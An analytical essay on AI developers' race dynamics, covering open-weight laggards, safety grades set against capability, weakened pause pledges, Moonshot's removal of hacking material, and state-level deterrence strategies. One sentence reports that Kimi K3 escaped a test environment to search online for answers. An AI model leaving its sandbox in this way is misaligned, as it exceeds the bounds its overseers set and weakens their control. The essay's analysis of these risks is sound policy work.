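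A lower price gives those customers a reason to choose the laggard. Mozilla found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points and cost 60% as much. Open weights bring in less money directly, because other companies can host the model, but Moonshot still sells access through its own service. TechInformed reports that the license for the earlier Kimi K3 required certain businesses selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above a certain size also had to display its brand.

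The developers' own reasons are partly about ambition. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as an advance in open intelligence that matches or approaches the strongest closed models. Moonshot built it by giving Kimi K3 much more later-stage training, in which a model practises tasks, instead of training a new base model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips and had never been money. Liang also said that open releases helped attract talented staff, and that keeping a model closed would protect a company only temporarily.

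If that is right, these developers face a different limit from the one that stopped Inflection. A start-up that runs out of money has to leave, but one that is only short of chips can keep training smaller or more efficient models. American export controls may therefore have affected how Chinese developers compete more than whether they compete.

### Safety grades and position

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the safety practices of AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The next table lists these grades beside each developer's best score on the Artificial Analysis index in late October or early November. The Artificial Analysis announcements used here give no score for Alibaba, xAI or Mistral.

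| Developer | Safety grade (score) | Previous grade, December 2025 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 58 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 50 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | 44 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | 32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | not given |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | not given |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | not given |

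The six developers with both capability and safety scores rank in the same order on each, except that Z.ai and DeepSeek tie on capability. Capability rank therefore predicts safety grades very well in this small group, but this doesn't show that falling behind makes a developer neglect safety, because several other things vary with rank.

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation for the pattern in the table. A company with large revenues can more easily afford safety staff, outside tests and long reports, and can more easily stay in front. Older companies have had more time to set up committees and procedures. Founders matter too. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic largely because of concerns about safety, while the Index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier AI. Any of these factors could produce the pattern even if no developer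 changed its behavior because of a rival's lead.

The Future of Life Institute notes that the grades of the three Chinese developers largely reflect Chinese regulation. It also notes that none of the three had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a developer that does careful work but publishes little would score poorly on them.

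The grades measure a developer's practices against a fixed standard, not how much danger its models create. A company with a weak model may get an F for having no plan for losing control of it, even though the model is unlikely to escape control. A leader with better procedures but a much more capable model could pose a greater risk. Theoretical models like Armstrong and colleagues' are about the chance of disaster, so the grades are only an indirect test of them.

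Changes in a developer's safety grade are better evidence than the grade itself, because its founders and country, which could also affect the grade, usually stay the same. Among the eight developers with an earlier grade, one of the three leaders (OpenAI) fell, as did three of the five behind them (Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek). But four developers picked at random from the eight would include at most one leader half the time. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while it was behind and spending heavily to catch up.

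xAI fits the idea of a laggard that cuts corners better than any other developer in the Index. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish with a model. A year later the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the dangers xAI tests for to its decisions about releases. Yet Grok 4 was at or near the front when it came out, so the company was also neglecting safety when it was not behind.

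### Leaders that weakened their promises

The leading developers have also cut back on their commitments. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of these companies cited what their competitors might do.

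OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allow for competition to affect their safety commitments. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with a narrower one, under which a delay depends partly on whether it has a significant lead.

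Anthropic's condition resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. In October 2026 the top two developers were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index. In the model, teams this close give up nearly all safety, but these two developers had the two highest safety grades. The model fits the direction in which developers' safety changed much better than its level.

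The contrast between leaders and laggards also partly reflects what each company had put on record. Most of the developers with the lowest grades had never published a full framework, so they had fewer promises to weaken.

### Moonshot removes cyberattack material

In October 2026, Moonshot, which the Index doesn't grade, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This would not be expected of a developer that was behind and desperate. The company said it did this because an open release should not push the limits of what freely available models can do.

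Moonshot tested both versions on exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot had been ahead of its open-weight rival on this test, and the cuts put it behind. The choice also matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. Forkast points out that users can quickly remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and nobody can recall the copies. Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it knowledge it never acquired.

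The sacrifice was limited, however. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. By Moonshot's own count, it also scored 65.7% on the terminal test, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5, so the company gave up little of what most customers pay for. Moonshot might also have removed hacking material to avoid further trouble, whatever its place in the race. The White House had accused it in July of using banned chips, and in August Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look for answers online.

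This case rules out the claim that a developer who is behind will always take all the capability it can get, though one case can't show that such developers are generally careful. The developer may have accepted the sacrifice partly because it was small. Armstrong and colleagues treat safety and speed as a single trade-off, but real safety measures vary widely in how much speed or capability a developer must give up.

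### Why a laggard can stay in second place

In most of the models covered so far, a laggard wins nothing unless it overtakes the leader. But an AI developer can earn money from second place, as a contestant can in a staged contest with prizes for single battles. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue.

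Following also costs less than leading, partly because a follower can skip approaches that have already failed. It can use distillation too, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this covertly and on a large scale with Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic has made similar accusations. It is uncertain how much of Kimi K3's ability, if any, came from Fable. In Sorokin and Matros's terms, the leader's effort becomes empowerment when the follower can copy it, because it makes the follower's own effort more productive.

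These two features combine in an invented example where trying to take the lead costs 100 and has a 20% chance of success. The leading model earns 300 and the second-place model earns 30. Following the leader costs only 15.

| | Second place earns 30 | Second place earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Try to lead | −16 | −40 |
| Follow | +15 | −15 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The laggard does best to follow if second place is profitable, and to quit if it isn't or if copying becomes so difficult that following costs more than 30. A follower of this kind neither quits nor gambles. Because it isn't trying to win, a larger lead discourages it only if customers stop wanting the older level of capability or there is less for it to copy.

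Followers can also affect the leader. Cloutier and colleagues describe a worry among investors that cheap, nearly equal models will destroy frontier developers' profits. That would shrink the prize for leading, and the leader may then be the one to cut back. No leader has yet cut back for this reason.

When a company has outside investors, the people who decide whether to race often bear little of the loss. Suppose that the founders in the example pay a tenth of the costs and keep 30% of the revenue. Trying to lead brings in 84 on average, so the founders expect to gain 0.3 × 84 − 10, or about 15, although the project loses 16 on average. Following would earn them only 7.5. They would therefore prefer to race for the lead if investors agreed to pay for it. Investors may agree if they are more optimistic than the founders or can spread the risk over many companies.

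Spending other people's money makes a laggard more persistent, while a generous offer from a larger company makes the laggard more willing to leave. Both happened at Inflection, which spent heavily with other people's money and then left through a deal with Microsoft. Character.AI has had a harder time since its own deal. Futurism reports that the company saves money by relying on open models but has always struggled to earn revenue.

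### Released models and internal ones

All the gaps above compare released models, but developers may have stronger unreleased ones. Raschka acknowledges that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The internal gap is the gap between releases, plus the time the leader held its model before release, minus the time the laggard held its own.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matches. If Anthropic had its model for 60 days before release and Moonshot had Kimi for 20 days before publishing the weights, the real gap would be 104 days. Moonshot offered Kimi through its own service on October 23, 12 days before publishing the weights, so the gap is 52 days when counted from the day customers could first use it. How long each developer had its model before anyone else could use it is unknown.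 Accounting for that time would probably lengthen the gap, and could do so by more than 12 days, because leading developers test their models at length before release.

A lagging developer can be discouraged only by the gap it knows about. One that is 104 days behind but believes it is only 52 days behind may keep trying for the lead after it should have settled for following. A shrinking public gap also may not mean that the leaders are slowing down.

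### Would a much larger lead end the competition?

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes that democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI. They would secure their supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. Amodei argues that even a temporary advantage might be enough if the offer won over enough other countries to isolate the adversaries. He calls the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

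*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes nearly the opposite prediction. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who a few months later took charge of Meta's effort to catch up. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI projects if it saw the rival approaching dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centers. Because each side could do this to the other, they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also warn that an American crash program to build superintelligence could provoke China instead of discouraging it.

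The two sides disagree mainly about what a laggard expects to lose. If the laggard would keep its independence and get a share of the benefits, as Amodei proposes, it loses little by accepting the offer. If it thinks the winner could disarm or overthrow it, even a risky attack may look better than waiting. The laggard also has to believe the promise, because a leader with overwhelming power could later withdraw it. However much it fears the winner, a state has less choice if it can't find or reach the other side's data centers to sabotage them.

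The company cases offer only limited support for Amodei's argument. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI left the race without retaliating, but they lost mostly investors' money, and larger companies paid them to leave. A government has no buyer, and may fear much worse than a financial loss. In that respect it is more like Meta, which spent more when it fell behind.

Chinese developers trail American ones and face export controls, but they have not left the contest, and no one has shown that they have sabotaged American training runs. However, the measured American lead is only a matter of months, and Chinese developers can still sell their models and learn from the leaders' models. Amodei and *Superintelligence Strategy* discuss a lead large enough to decide who holds power, which no developer or country has yet had.
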